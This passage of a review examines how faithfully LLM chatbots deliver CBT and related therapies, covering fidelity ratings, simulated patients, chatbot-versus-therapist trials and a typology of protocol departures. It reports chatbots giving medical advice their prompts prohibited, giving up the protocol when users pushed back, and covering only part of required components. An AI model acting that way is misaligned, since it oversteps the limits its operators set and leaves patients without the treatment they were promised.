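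The average across all 48 sessions is more dependable than individual ratings because their errors partly cancel out. If all the disagreement came from some clinicians being harsher than others, a rough calculation from the published figures puts the true average within about 0.6 points of 4.03. Even with the ICC at the bottom of its interval, the true average would probably be above 3. But averaging cannot remove a bias that all the clinicians share, such as leniency towards well-written text.

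The count of 13 satisfactory components is less certain. The chatbot's rating for encouraging the patient to track activities and mood was only 0.02 points above the threshold for satisfactory, and its rating for explaining positive reinforcement was 0.08 points below it. With other raters, the count could easily have been 12 or 14.

### Good at procedure, weaker at judgement

Kuhlmeier's explanation for the pattern is that the chatbot did well when a step had an explicit procedural goal and worse when it had to judge what the patient had said. The clinicians' written comments support this. The clinicians praised the sessions' clear structure, but called some sessions superficial and wanted the chatbot to check whether activities, solutions and rewards were suitable.

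In one session, for instance, the chatbot accepted an evening nap as a positive activity without checking whether it was appropriate. A nap may be pleasant, but it can disrupt sleep at night, and behavioural activation is meant to draw people out of the withdrawal that keeps them depressed. A therapist would probably have asked how the patient was sleeping and how they usually felt after a nap. Because a nap is easy to schedule, a chatbot can complete the planning step with an activity that does the patient little good.

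The two lowest-rated sessions went wrong when the patient stopped following the chatbot's lead. One patient treated the chatbot as a source of information and asked broad questions about motivation, stress and social skills. The other kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" In both cases, the chatbot answered each question as it came and did not return to the protocol.

Poor judgement does not fully explain the lowest scores, because a chatbot needs little clinical judgement to explain positive reinforcement or to tell a patient how to keep a mood diary. The instructions for these steps may have been too vague, which should be easier to fix than an inability to recognize a bad plan. Both steps also come late in the session, when a model may be following its prompt less closely.

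### Four proposed repairs

Kuhlmeier proposes a change to the prompt for each of the main problems:

| Problem | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot explained positive reinforcement inconsistently | Break the instruction into small steps | Define reinforcement with an analogy, contrast natural rewards with self-chosen ones, then check that the user has understood |
| Its instructions for tracking mood were vague | Supply a fixed template | Note the activity, the time, mood before and after from 0 to 10, and anything noticed |
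| It accepted activities and rewards without checking them | Write decision rules into the prompt | If the user chooses food as a reward, accept this but look for at least one alternative |
| It abandoned the protocol when users asked questions or expressed doubts | Add instructions for returning to the task | Briefly acknowledge the question, say that the plan is meant to help with it, and continue |

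The team has not tested these repairs, and Kuhlmeier presents them as hypotheses. The smaller steps and the template seem the most likely to work because they give the model specific content to deliver. Decision rules cover only the cases someone anticipated, so a rule about food would not have caught the evening nap.

The instructions for returning to the task might work for the patient who wanted general information, but they suit the doubtful patient less well. A patient who asks what happens if the plan doesn't help has raised a fair question, and replying that the plan is designed to help dismisses it. The chatbot would do better to ask what the patient expects to go wrong, since the protocol already has a phase for solving such problems.

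All four repairs also make the prompt longer, so a repair to one step could worsen the chatbot's delivery of another. Developers can check for this by testing the revised chatbot with the same simulated patients and having clinicians rate the new sessions.

### Simulated patients as a test

Simulated patients make tests easy to repeat and, as Huang and colleagues point out, spare developers from managing risk and obtaining consent at scale. But they are useful only if they present a chatbot with the difficulties that real patients would.

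The clinicians were not convinced that Kuhlmeier's simulated patients behaved like real ones. They rated the patients 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity and the difficulty of conducting the session only 1.23. They found the life stories plausible but the behaviour too compliant, especially when the chatbot asked for enjoyable activities. One clinician said that real patients usually begin by saying they don't know any. Depression often takes away interest in things people used to enjoy, so naming such activities is one of the hardest parts of the treatment, and the simulated patients did it easily.

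The team had tried to make some of the patients difficult. The prompts described about half of them as less open to suggestions and, separately, about half as having a negative attitude towards chatbots. The low difficulty rating suggests that these descriptions did not change the patients' behaviour much. Clinicians rated patients with a negative attitude as more authentic than those with a positive one (3.16 against 2.30), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

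This compliance probably inflated the Q-BAS scores. In the two sessions that failed, the patient took control of the conversation or kept expressing doubt. If real patients do this in more than two of every 48 sessions, the chatbot will fail more often than the average score suggests.

GPT-4o also played both sides, which may have made the conversations smoother than they would be with a person, since the two sides share the same habits of language and are less likely to misunderstand each other. Huang and colleagues avoided pairing a model with itself by using OpenAI's o3-mini to play the patients, but this doesn't necessarily make the patients realistic. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3 Opus played clients with problems at work, and GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor in 12 of the 18 sessions.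 Counselling experts rated the clients' naturalness at 4.65 out of 10 and described them as compliant, formal and repetitive.

Simulated patients may be more realistic when they are based on a more detailed description of how the patient thinks. *PATIENT-Ψ* (2024) presents simulated patients based on cognitive models, the structured accounts of a patient's beliefs and reactions that CBT therapists use. Experts judged them closer to real patients than a plain GPT-4 patient. One expert explained that the PATIENT-Ψ patients had thoughts and feelings about the therapist's questions, while the plain version mostly stated facts. They could still be too easy to treat, however.

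Each of Kuhlmeier's simulated patients also had only one session, so the study cannot show how much the scores would change on a second run.

The most serious gap is that the sessions never tested the chatbot's emergency procedure. The descriptions of the severely depressed patients, including Kira's, mentioned suicidal thoughts, but none of these patients stated them explicitly during a session. The clinicians gave 44 of the 48 sessions the top score for safety, and the average was 5.90. These scores show that the messages were harmless in fairly calm conversations, but not that the chatbot would respond properly in a crisis.

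Part of the problem may be that the procedure depends on the user to raise the subject. A therapist who met someone as depressed as Kira would normally ask. Kuhlmeier suggests scripted tests in which a patient moves from vague hopelessness to explicit suicidal thoughts, so that testers can see whether and when the referral appears. Similar scripts could cover abuse, self-harm and psychosis. Scripted tests would be more informative than further ordinary sessions, which may never reach a crisis.

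### Chatbots for motivational interviewing

Compliant clients are a particular problem when testing motivational interviewing, because counsellors need to show how they respond to a client who argues against change. Kiuchi and colleagues had 15 experts rate the sessions from 1 to 5 on scales adapted from the MITI. The clients resisted so little that the experts had few chances to see the counsellor soften resistance. On the scale for that skill, the ICC for a single rater was only 0.03.

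The study also compared two prompts for GPT-4-turbo. One gave the model little more than a role, while the other guided it through the client's concern, hopes, past efforts and next steps, and required two reflections before each question. The structured prompt raised the average score for overall quality from 2.39 to 3.22 and for partnership from 2.09 to 3.20. But many of the reflections just paraphrased what the client had said and missed the feelings or mixed motives behind it. The model's reflections could follow the two-reflection rule without capturing more of what the client meant, much as Kuhlmeier's chatbot could complete a planning step with an unsuitable activity.

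Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, used existing transcripts instead of simulated patients. At each therapist turn, a model read the original conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. The transcript didn't change, so at the next turn the model saw the therapist's original words instead of its own reply.

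Ten models did this for 96 transcripts that the researchers had written from training videos and memories of clients. Eight reached at least "fair" on all four of the MITI's summary measures. The researchers then tested the best three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Gemma 3, on 34 real sessions from an addiction clinic in India. At least 96% of their reflections were complex, meaning that they added to what the client had said, compared with 39% for the psychiatrist who held the sessions. Gemini ranked first overall in 26 of the 34 sessions.

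Jha and colleagues warn that the scale itself may have produced this advantage. It always credits a complex reflection but gives no credit for a well-timed "yeah", which may help the client keep talking. The psychiatrist's typical turn was seven words long, while the models' ranged from 27 to about 46. A real client might soon tire of such long replies to every remark.

The method also cannot show whether a model would deliver a whole session faithfully. The psychiatrist had already kept the conversation on course, and the client never reacted to the model's replies, so the model could not have lost control of a session as Kuhlmeier's chatbot did.

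Results from live conversations are weaker. Jha and colleagues cite a study by Oster and colleagues in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors playing clients. It scored 2.5 out of 5 on the technical side of motivational interviewing and 2.7 on the relational side, below the "fair" thresholds of 3 and 3.5. The reason for the gap is unclear, because the actors may have been harder to respond to than a transcript, and GPT-4o also had a simpler prompt.

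Many studies of these chatbots don't measure fidelity. Jha and colleagues cite a review in which only six of 15 studies did. One reason is the work involved. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), which describes a system for smokers, notes that coding sessions by hand takes a long time and requires experts.

### Chatbots for problem-solving therapy

Problem-solving therapy should suit a chatbot because it has a few clear steps: identify a problem, set a goal, explore solutions and make a plan. In an early test, *Toward Large Language Models as a Therapeutic Tool* (Filienko, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT models deliver only the opening part, in which the therapist assesses symptoms to help set a goal. Better prompts improved the delivery, but limitations remained.

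Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-help psychological intervention for young individuals during the post-COVID-19 era*, built a GPT-4 chatbot to deliver the full sequence. Seven counselling students trained in the therapy talked to it about their own problems, then rated how well it had followed the process, giving it an average of 8.43 out of 10. This is encouraging, but the score comes from a single question, and the students were judging conversations in which they had been the client. A satisfied user could give the chatbot an 8 even if it had skipped one of the four steps.

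Mo and colleagues then randomly assigned 100 young adults to use either this chatbot or GPT-4 with a one-sentence prompt. Users of the therapy chatbot rated it higher for helping them understand their problem (40.0 against 36.4 out of 50) and find ways to solve it (48.0 against 43.4 out of 60). The two groups' ratings of their relationship with the chatbot did not differ reliably. The structured prompt seems to have made the conversations more useful, but users' ratings don't measure which steps of the treatment the chatbot delivered.

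User ratings may also fail to distinguish between versions of a chatbot. In *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers*, Wang, Carrington and colleagues (2025) asked 28 caregivers to talk to four versions for five minutes each. Some versions combined problem-solving therapy with motivational interviewing or with an analysis of the events leading up to a problem. The caregivers' ratings of empathy and their relationship with the chatbot did not differ significantly between versions, and the study did not measure fidelity.

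Problem-solving therapy has lacked a fidelity scale with good evidence of reliability. *Development and preliminary inter-rater reliability of the new PROOF tool* introduces one with 14 yes-or-no items for adherence and eight items for competence. Seven specialists used it to rate seven transcripts of human-led sessions from a trial in Zimbabwe, and agreed on 90.4% of the adherence judgments and 82.5% of the competence judgments. These percentages include agreement by chance, and the sample of seven transcripts is small. But raters need only a transcript to use the scale, so researchers could try it on chatbot sessions.

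## Chatbots and human therapists scored on the same CBT scale

Kuhlmeier's study had no human therapist for comparison. Three studies have used the CTRS to compare chatbots with human therapists, and their results conflict.

In a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Rollwage and colleagues assigned 227 people to a live text session with a language model alone, the same model with Limbic's clinical reasoning layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. The chatbots with the layer outscored the therapists. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener and colleagues gave 65 students one session each with a chatbot, which scored slightly lower than human therapists had in 18 earlier studies. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5* (2025), Acevedo, Aneja and colleagues compared one session by ChatGPT-3.5 with one by a psychiatrist, who scored higher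 on most items.

| | Rollwage and colleagues | Herbener and colleagues | Acevedo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3, with or without Limbic's layer | A locally hosted model, with a second model guiding the phases | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| Human side | Six licensed CBT therapists, by text | Published scores from 18 studies | One psychiatrist, by text |
| Patients | 227 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety | 65 students with mild to moderate distress | One person playing a patient |
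| Raters | 22 clinicians | Trained graduate students | 75 professionals and trainees |
| Blinding | Raters did not know who had delivered each session | Raters knew they were scoring a chatbot | Raters did not know that AI was involved |
| CTRS result | With the layer, 43% above the plain models and also above the therapists | Chatbot 38.1, therapists 40.3 (out of 66) | Top mark for agenda from 52% of raters for the psychiatrist, 28% for ChatGPT |
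| Run by | Limbic, which sells the layer | Researchers led from Aarhus University | University researchers |

Herbener and colleagues released their study as a preprint and then published it in a journal. Dolan reported on the journal version. The two versions have the same title, the same 65 students and the same 18 human studies, so they count as one study.

Comparisons like these are still rare. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found ten studies in which models supported treatment, and only two of them compared the models with human CBT therapists.

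### What the scores mean

Limbic reports only comparisons, without total scores. If the plain models averaged 28 points, a 43% improvement would bring the layered models to 40, the usual benchmark for competence. If the plain models averaged 35, the layered models would reach 50. Limbic's summary omits both averages and doesn't specify whether the plain models scored above or below the therapists. If they scored below, the result would be partly consistent with that of Acevedo and colleagues, who also found that a general-purpose model did worse than a clinician.

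In the trial, 74.3% of "AI-powered sessions" did better than the top tenth of therapists' sessions, which probably means they scored above the cutoff for that top tenth. If the chatbots and therapists had been equally good, only about 10% would have done so. But Limbic's website attributes the figure to "clinician wellbeing ratings", a phrase that does not appear in the company's press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, so it is unclear whether the figure refers to the CTRS. If the trial's three arms were about equal in size, roughly 76 people saw a therapist, and the top tenth was only seven or eight sessions.

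Herbener and colleagues found a small gap of 2.2 points out of 66. The preprint reports this as 0.296 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 7 points. Huang and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.59 from the early study of the CTRS. At that reliability, one rater's score for one session would typically be off by nearly 5 points. The chatbot reached 40 points in 30 of its 65 sessions, but other raters could have placed quite a few sessions on the other side of that threshold. The average is less sensitive to such errors because they partly cancel out.

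Acevedo and colleagues report that 24% of raters gave the psychiatrist the top score of 6 for guided discovery, while 12% gave it to ChatGPT. For asking the patient for feedback, 29% gave the top score to the psychiatrist and 9% to ChatGPT. A press release, the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025), presents the feedback percentages as ratings of overall effectiveness, although they cover only one item on the scale.

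In the abstract, the researchers also describe the raters' scores for understanding the patient's inner reality as similar, although 36% of raters gave the psychiatrist a high rating and only 19% gave ChatGPT one. The difference (p = 0.004) missed the strict threshold they had set for statistical significance (p < 0.001), but that doesn't show that the two were similar, and the result leans towards the psychiatrist.

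### Differences between the chatbots

In Rollwage and colleagues' trial, the layer raised scores by 43% on the same underlying models. The chatbot in Herbener and colleagues' study scored only about 5% below human therapists, so a change in the chatbot's design could easily reverse that gap.

The two systems also addressed different problems. Herbener and colleagues' second model only kept the session moving through its phases. Limbic's layer also reviews and refines each draft reply before the patient sees it, according to Intelligibberish's news article *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026). If the article is right, Limbic's layer could correct a poorly chosen question, which Herbener and colleagues' second model could not do.

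ChatGPT-3.5 is several generations old. The psychiatrist David Gratzer, reviewing the study in August 2025, noted that ChatGPT had reached version 5 and wondered whether a similar study in a couple of years would have such a lopsided result. Acevedo and colleagues limit their conclusion to "this specific implementation".

But the 43% may overstate what the layer adds, because that figure depends on how well Limbic prompted the plain models. In Kiuchi and colleagues' study of motivational interviewing, a more structured prompt alone raised GPT-4-turbo's ratings considerably. Limbic's summary does not describe the prompts for the plain models. A fairer test would compare the layer with the best prompt an independent team could write.

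### Therapists who had to type

The therapists in Rollwage and colleagues' trial worked entirely by text, without tone of voice, facial expressions or pauses. They also had to type their replies, whereas a model can produce a long, well-organized paragraph in seconds. The model can therefore probably fit more of what earns points on the CTRS into a session of limited length, such as an agenda, a summary and a homework task.

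Herbener and colleagues' comparison instead put the chatbot at a disadvantage. The CTRS was designed for audio and video recordings, and the published scores presumably came mostly from spoken sessions. The chatbot's raters had only a transcript, which may have made its interpersonal skills harder to judge. The text format may therefore have lowered the human scores in one study and the chatbot's scores in the other, which would help explain why their results differ.

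However, the psychiatrist in Acevedo and colleagues' study outscored ChatGPT-3.5 despite holding a 45-minute session through Zoom's text chat, without sound or video.

The trial is good evidence about therapy by text and weaker evidence about a therapist in a room or on a video call. Limbic's chatbots and the therapists worked under the same conditions, as an experiment requires, and text is how people would use the chatbot. But the same conditions can suit one side better. Recruiting therapists with years of practice in text-based therapy would make the comparison fairer without changing the format.

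### A live comparison group or published scores

The main strength of Limbic's trial is its live comparison group. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot or a therapist, and the same pool of clinicians scored both, so any harshness in the scoring would have affected both groups.

Herbener and colleagues, however, compared their chatbot with therapists from 18 earlier studies, who saw other patients and were scored by other raters. Herbener told Dolan that the severity of patients' problems and the raters' habits could both have biased the comparison. The students who used the chatbot had problems such as worrying, perfectionism and anxiety about giving presentations, and the researchers excluded anyone with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder. Such clients are probably easier to treat than many patients in the earlier studies, which would have raised the chatbot's score. Having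 only one 30-minute session would have lowered it, since some items on the scale assume that the therapist has met the patient before.

The chatbot's ranking also depended heavily on which human studies it was compared with:

| Human studies | Number | Chatbot's difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.296 |
| High methodological quality | 6 | −0.083 (not significant) |
| Medium methodological quality | 5 | +0.516 |

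That leaves six studies, presumably of lower quality. If every study counts equally, a rough calculation gives the chatbot's difference from them:

(6 × −0.083 + 5 × 0.516 + 6 × d) ÷ 17 = −0.296, so d ≈ −1.19

Therapists in those six studies must therefore have outscored the chatbot by more than one standard deviation. The main result, that the chatbot was less competent than human therapists, comes mostly from the least trustworthy studies. A fairer reading is that it scored about as well as the therapists in the best studies.

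Those therapists may not be typical either. The chatbot's score of 38.1 is close to the average for the community therapists in Goldberg and colleagues' study six months after CBT training, and far above their average before training.

One of Herbener and colleagues' main findings doesn't depend on the disputed comparison. The chatbot fell short of the competence benchmark in more than half of its sessions, and its performance varied widely from one student to the next. Herbener told Dolan that this variation surprised the team. It matters because a patient can get a poor session even when the average is acceptable.

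That variation also weakens the other two studies. Limbic's human results come from six therapists, or about 13 sessions each if the arms were the same size, so two weak therapists could have noticeably lowered the human average. Acevedo and colleagues had only two transcripts, one from ChatGPT and one from a human therapist. Their 75 raters could measure the quality of those transcripts precisely, but adding more raters would not show how ChatGPT would handle other patients.

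### Who did the rating, and what they knew

The raters' experience also varied widely between studies. Limbic used 22 expert clinicians, while Herbener and colleagues used graduate students trained to use the scale. Acevedo and colleagues surveyed 208 mental health professionals and trainees, of whom 75 finished. Gratzer notes that 72% of those 75 were medical or allied health students and 3%, or about two people, were psychiatrists. Some 63% were at least somewhat familiar with CBT, and the other 37% knew little about the treatment they were rating.

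Raters' experience may affect how generously they score. If the 0.7-point gap between licensed psychotherapists and trainees in Kuhlmeier's study was real and applied to each of the CTRS's 11 items, it would total 7.7 points, more than three times the difference between Herbener and colleagues' chatbot and the human average. If the graduate students who rated that chatbot were stricter than the raters in the earlier studies, the chatbot may have been as good as the therapists or better.

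Herbener and colleagues' raters also knew that a chatbot had delivered every session, which could have made them more critical or more easily impressed. The other studies concealed this, but raters can often guess. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians whether a human or a model had written each of ten short replies, which offer far fewer clues than a whole session. The clinicians correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the model's.

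Acevedo and colleagues went furthest in blinding raters by not telling them that AI was involved. Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) reports that some raters still commented that one of the therapists sounded like an AI program. Limbic could test whether recognizing the AI influenced its own ratings by checking whether its result holds among raters who guess a transcript's source wrongly.

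### Commercial interest

Ten Limbic researchers led the trial of a system that the company sells to health services, which is a good reason to examine the trial closely but not to dismiss it. *AI Outperformed Therapists*, a summary by the mental health company Emora Health, notes that the researchers registered their plans in advance. Together with random assignment and blinded raters, this makes it hard to bias the scores once a trial is under way. It also counts in Limbic's favor that the layer improved models from four different companies.

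These safeguards do less to protect the decisions made before the first session, such as which therapists to hire, how to prompt the plain models and whether everyone should type. They also don't cover how the company presents its results. According to the press release, clinicians preferred the layered chatbots 82.7% of the time, but the comparison was with the plain models. Neither the summary nor the press release gives an equivalent figure for how often clinicians preferred the layered chatbots to the therapists.

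Therapist Brief, a newsletter for therapists, argues that independent replication is more important when a company does the research, though such research isn't necessarily invalid. Replicating this trial requires Limbic's cooperation because the layer is proprietary. An outside team could run the trial with access to the system, choose its own therapists and publish the transcripts.

Universities ran the other two studies, whose abstracts name no funder. The researchers had less to gain financially, but clinicians studying a possible replacement for clinicians also have some stake in the result. Herbener and colleagues reported that the chatbot they had built themselves fell short, which makes their finding more credible.

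### Where each side gains and loses points

A total score can hide differences in particular skills. Herbener and colleagues' chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills, such as empathy, validation and collaboration, but worse on CBT techniques, including finding the patient's key beliefs, guiding patients to their own conclusions and adapting the treatment to the person.

Iftikhar and colleagues found almost the reverse in 2024, when they compared a model with volunteer peer counsellors. The volunteers had 25 to 40 hours of training in CBT and worked on a text-based support platform. Seven of them spent about a year refining a prompt that told an OpenAI model to follow the same method, moving from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They tested it in 109 sessions, talking to the model about their own problems.

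The researchers then took 27 real sessions between users and human counsellors and recreated each one with the model. When the model asked a question, they pasted in the user's most fitting message from the original session. Three licensed psychologists scored both versions:

| CTRS item (0 to 6) | Peer counsellors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Understanding | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Collaboration | 4.12 | 2.9 |
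| Pacing | 3.65 | 3.4 |
| Guided discovery | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Application of CBT techniques | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The peer counsellors strayed from the method more than the model did. They often started without a clear agenda, chatted about other things and talked about their own lives. The model kept to the method but explained it at length and told users what to conclude. One psychologist compared its approach to painting by numbers. A supervisor had taught her to start that way, following the manual exactly and becoming more flexible with experience.

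The counsellors and the model scored nearly the same on pacing, but for different reasons. The counsellors lost points for wandering off the subject, while the model lost them for rushing into CBT before establishing what the problem was. The pacing score alone doesn't distinguish between these faults.

The recreated sessions probably exaggerate the model's weakness in collaboration. The users had written their messages to someone else, so they could not object to a lecture or build on a good question from the model. Collaboration and guided discovery both depend on such responses. The students in Herbener and colleagues' study could respond to the chatbot, which scored well on collaboration. But the model in the recreated sessions did produce the long explanations itself, so the psychologists had good reason to mark them down.

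The chatbots were weak at guided discovery in all three university studies. Raters of ChatGPT-3.5 said it asked too few questions and failed to follow up on answers. They also found its advice generic because it suggested many mindfulness exercises without explaining how the patient could fit them into daily life. Some raters (7%) also criticized the psychiatrist for sticking too rigidly to the session's agenda.

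Limbic's results conflict with this pattern. Rollwage and colleagues report that the layered chatbots outscored therapists on every skill they assessed, including guided discovery. The layer may have fixed the problem, perhaps by catching replies that lecture the patient. But Huang and colleagues' two raters agreed least on guided discovery, so a high score on it needs more evidence than a high score on most other items. Readers could judge the ratings for themselves if Limbic published some transcripts with each rater's scores.

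### Ratings of single written replies

Scoring a single reply is quicker than scoring a session, and chatbots tend to do well when scored this way. Lamm and colleagues used this approach with *One Step at a Time*, an online CBT programme for functional somatic disorder, which causes persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Therapists in such programmes spend much of their time writing to patients, so the researchers wanted to know whether a model could draft the messages.

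The team wrote five messages from invented patients. Psychologists who had worked in the programme answered each one, and so did Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that the team ran on its own computers to keep patient data private. The model's prompt contained a shortened treatment protocol because the full one was too long to fit. The team used the model's first reply to each message.

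The 54 clinicians rated replies from the therapists and the model on a scale of 1 to 5. Both averaged 4.13 for adherence to the protocol. The therapists scored slightly higher for helpfulness (3.93 against 3.85), and the model scored higher for empathy (4.31 against 4.08). Only the difference in empathy was statistically significant.

The tie on adherence is weaker evidence than it looks because raters answered only one question, whether the information in the reply aligned with the protocol. A reply can align with the protocol and still leave out the step the patient needs next. Of the 54 raters, 24 had never delivered CBT online, though all could open a short description of the programme.

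The raters' comments showed a larger difference between the model and the therapists than their scores did. They described the model's replies as well written but generic, sometimes too empathetic and not challenging enough, and some worried that its advice could encourage patients to keep avoiding things. They found the therapists' replies less polished but more concrete and personal. Only 30 raters left comments, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so, so the comments may exaggerate the model's faults.

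A newer model did much better in *Mind Companion* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 on acceptance and commitment therapy, a therapy related to CBT. Eleven raters, nearly all licensed therapists or psychiatrists, compared the model's replies with what a human therapist had said at the same point in a session. The raters didn't know which replies were the model's. They gave its replies 5.30 for overall quality and the therapist's 3.52, and judged 90% of the model's replies to be consistent with the treatment, compared with 38% of the therapist's.

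The newer model may explain only part of that gap. Lamm and colleagues' therapists spent 15 to 25 minutes on each reply and knew that it had to stand on its own. A therapist in the middle of a session may ask a short question that makes sense only once the patient has answered it, and a rater who sees only that question will probably give it little credit. Similarly, Iftikhar and colleagues note that raters often prefer a long, warm message when they see it alone, but the psychologists who read whole sessions found that a series of such messages left the user little room to speak.

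## How a chatbot departs from the protocol

A chatbot can write a series of good replies and still fail to deliver a treatment. Researchers look for these failures by comparing the whole conversation with the protocol and sorting the departures into types. The most detailed analysis of this kind is Viranda and colleagues' study of a GPT-4o voice assistant for older adults.

### Types of departure

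Viranda and colleagues measured omissions separately from drift, which they divided into content drift, functional drift, process drift, boundary violations and misgrounded replies. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes two further problems. Users can steer a chatbot towards the answers they want, and a chatbot can stick to its method and ignore the patient. The examples below are invented, and most involve the young woman who wants to go swimming.

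| Departure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A required component never appears | The chatbot never asks what might keep her from the pool |
| Content drift | The conversation moves to something outside the session's goal | It spends several turns comparing swimming strokes |
| Functional drift | The chatbot does something this session does not allow | In a session meant only to assess her mood, it teaches her a breathing exercise |
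| Process drift | The content fits, but the procedure is wrong | It asks about sleep, friends and work in a single message |
| Boundary violation | The chatbot steps outside its role | She mentions a sore shoulder, and it recommends a painkiller and a dose |
| Misgrounded reply | The reply relies on something she did not say | It congratulates her on last week's swim, which she had only planned |
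| Steering by the user | The chatbot gives up the protocol to go along with her | She insists that exercise never helps, and it agrees and drops the plan |
| Rigid adherence | The chatbot follows the steps without regard to her situation | She says the pool has closed, and it asks which day she will swim |

The same reply can be a departure in one session and a required step in another. A breathing exercise has no place in an assessment but may belong in a session on stress, so a rater needs the protocol for each session. Types of departure can also overlap: saying goodbye too early is process drift, and it also causes an omission if the chatbot had steps left to deliver.

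### What the voice assistant left out

The assistant, called ARC, ran on a version of GPT-4o from December 2024. Eighty people aged 65 to 80 talked to it on a tablet twice a day for three days. Viranda and colleagues recruited them online rather than through a clinic, and most had used ChatGPT before. A typical session lasted six minutes and included about ten turns from ARC.

Each participant could complete six different sessions. Two were check-ins that only asked about mood or memory. "Exploring Your Past" asked people to recall and reflect on their lives, and "Memory and Thinking Skills" taught strategies such as linking items in a mental picture. The physical and social wellness sessions combined behavioural activation with motivational interviewing to help people make a small plan, for instance to sleep better or see friends more often.

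ARC's prompt for each session set out the goal, the required components, the limits and the end point. The team then calculated structure coverage, the share of the session's required stages that ARC delivered, and component coverage, the share of required elements from the underlying treatments, such as drawing out a person's own reasons for change. GPT-5.4-mini applied the team's coding manual to 449 of the 473 sessions, and its labels for drift were less reliable than those for coverage.

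| Session | Structure coverage | Component coverage | ARC's turns labelled as drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and thinking check-in | 94.8% | 92.2% | 11.5% |
| Mental health check-in | 94.3% | 90.9% | 7.9% |
| Exploring Your Past | 89.0% | 85.5% | 2.0% |
| Memory and Thinking Skills | 68.1% | 80.4% | 11.4% |
| Social wellness | 72.6% | 59.0% | 5.2% |
| Physical wellness | 69.5% | 54.1% | 24.4% |

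The coverage figures are statistical estimates that allow for each person having several sessions, while the drift figures are simple shares of turns.

ARC did best when it mainly had to ask questions and listen, and worst in the two wellness sessions, where it had to help someone decide on a change and plan it. In the physical wellness session, it delivered little more than half of the elements that make the session a treatment rather than a chat about health. Newer models may have a similar weakness, since those that Baldo and colleagues tested in 2026 also asked many questions but rarely taught a skill.

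### Why omissions are hard to notice

Readers can spot a reply that drifts from the protocol by reading the transcript, but they can find an omitted step only by comparing the transcript with a list of the steps the session should have included. Software that checks each reply for drift would miss the omission, because no single reply is at fault and the missing step could still come later in the session.

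The grader found no drift in 62 of the 74 social wellness sessions, yet ARC delivered on average only 59% of the required treatment components.

Fluent conversation makes departures from the protocol harder to spot. Suppose a man says he would like to see more of his brother, and ARC asks what they used to do together. That is a sensible reply, and so is a follow-up question about their fishing trips. But after six minutes, the conversation may have been pleasant without producing a plan for him to call his brother. Viranda and colleagues point out that an appropriate next reply does not guarantee progress through the treatment.

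Users can't be expected to notice either, because they have never seen the protocol. Participants gave ARC fairly good ratings, but the ratings did not follow coverage from day to day. The average usefulness rating was 3.63 out of 5 on the first day, when both sessions were check-ins with more than 90% coverage. It rose to 3.93 on the second day, which included physical wellness, and this was the highest of the three days.

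People may have rated the second day highest because talking about sleep and exercise felt more useful than answering a series of questions about symptoms, or because of the order of the days, which never changed. The ratings therefore don't show that people prefer incomplete sessions, but a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the second day went best.

Participants also overestimated how far ARC had adapted to them. They rated it 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5 for tailoring the conversation to their health, abilities and preferences. But when the team compared ARC's replies with the background information in its prompts, the replies were only slightly closer (0.08 standard deviations) to the participant's own information than to other people's. A friendly conversation about the right subject was apparently enough to make the sessions feel personal.

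### When the assistant drifted

The grader labelled 455 of ARC's 4,338 turns (10.5%) as drift. Most sessions (289) had no drift, while the other 160 averaged nearly three drift turns each, so the overall rate describes few individual sessions.

The team grouped consecutive drifting turns into 214 episodes. Functional drift occurred in 54% of them, boundary violations in 37% and process drift in 12%, with some episodes containing more than one type. Content drift and misgrounded replies were rare, so ARC seldom strayed from the subject, but it often responded in ways the session did not allow.

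The type of drift depended on the session. In the memory check-in, 34 of the 38 episodes involved functional drift. The check-ins were for assessment only, and ARC's prompt prohibited setting goals or recommending actions. But a helpful assistant would normally offer a memory tip to a participant who mentions forgetting names. The tip might be good advice, but it turns the assessment into an unplanned treatment and can influence later answers.

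In physical wellness, 49 of the 65 episodes involved a boundary violation. ARC's instructions barred it from giving medical advice, and such advice probably comes up more in a conversation about sleep, exercise and physical limitations than in one about childhood memories.

Drift was also more common later in the session. In physical wellness, it rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth of the conversation to 38% at 60% to 70% of the way through (95% confidence interval 25% to 50%). Sessions had about ten turns, so ARC's seventh turn left the protocol in more than a third of these sessions. By then, ARC should have been moving from reflection to a plan, so the task had changed as well as the length of the conversation. Drift also peaked late in the two check-ins and the memory skills session, at 20% to 30%, but never exceeded 11% in the other two sessions. Viranda and colleagues did not test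 these patterns statistically.

### Treatments that require distress

ARC's memory tips were helpful but out of place. Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argued in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* that a similar conflict is far more serious in treatments that deliberately cause distress.

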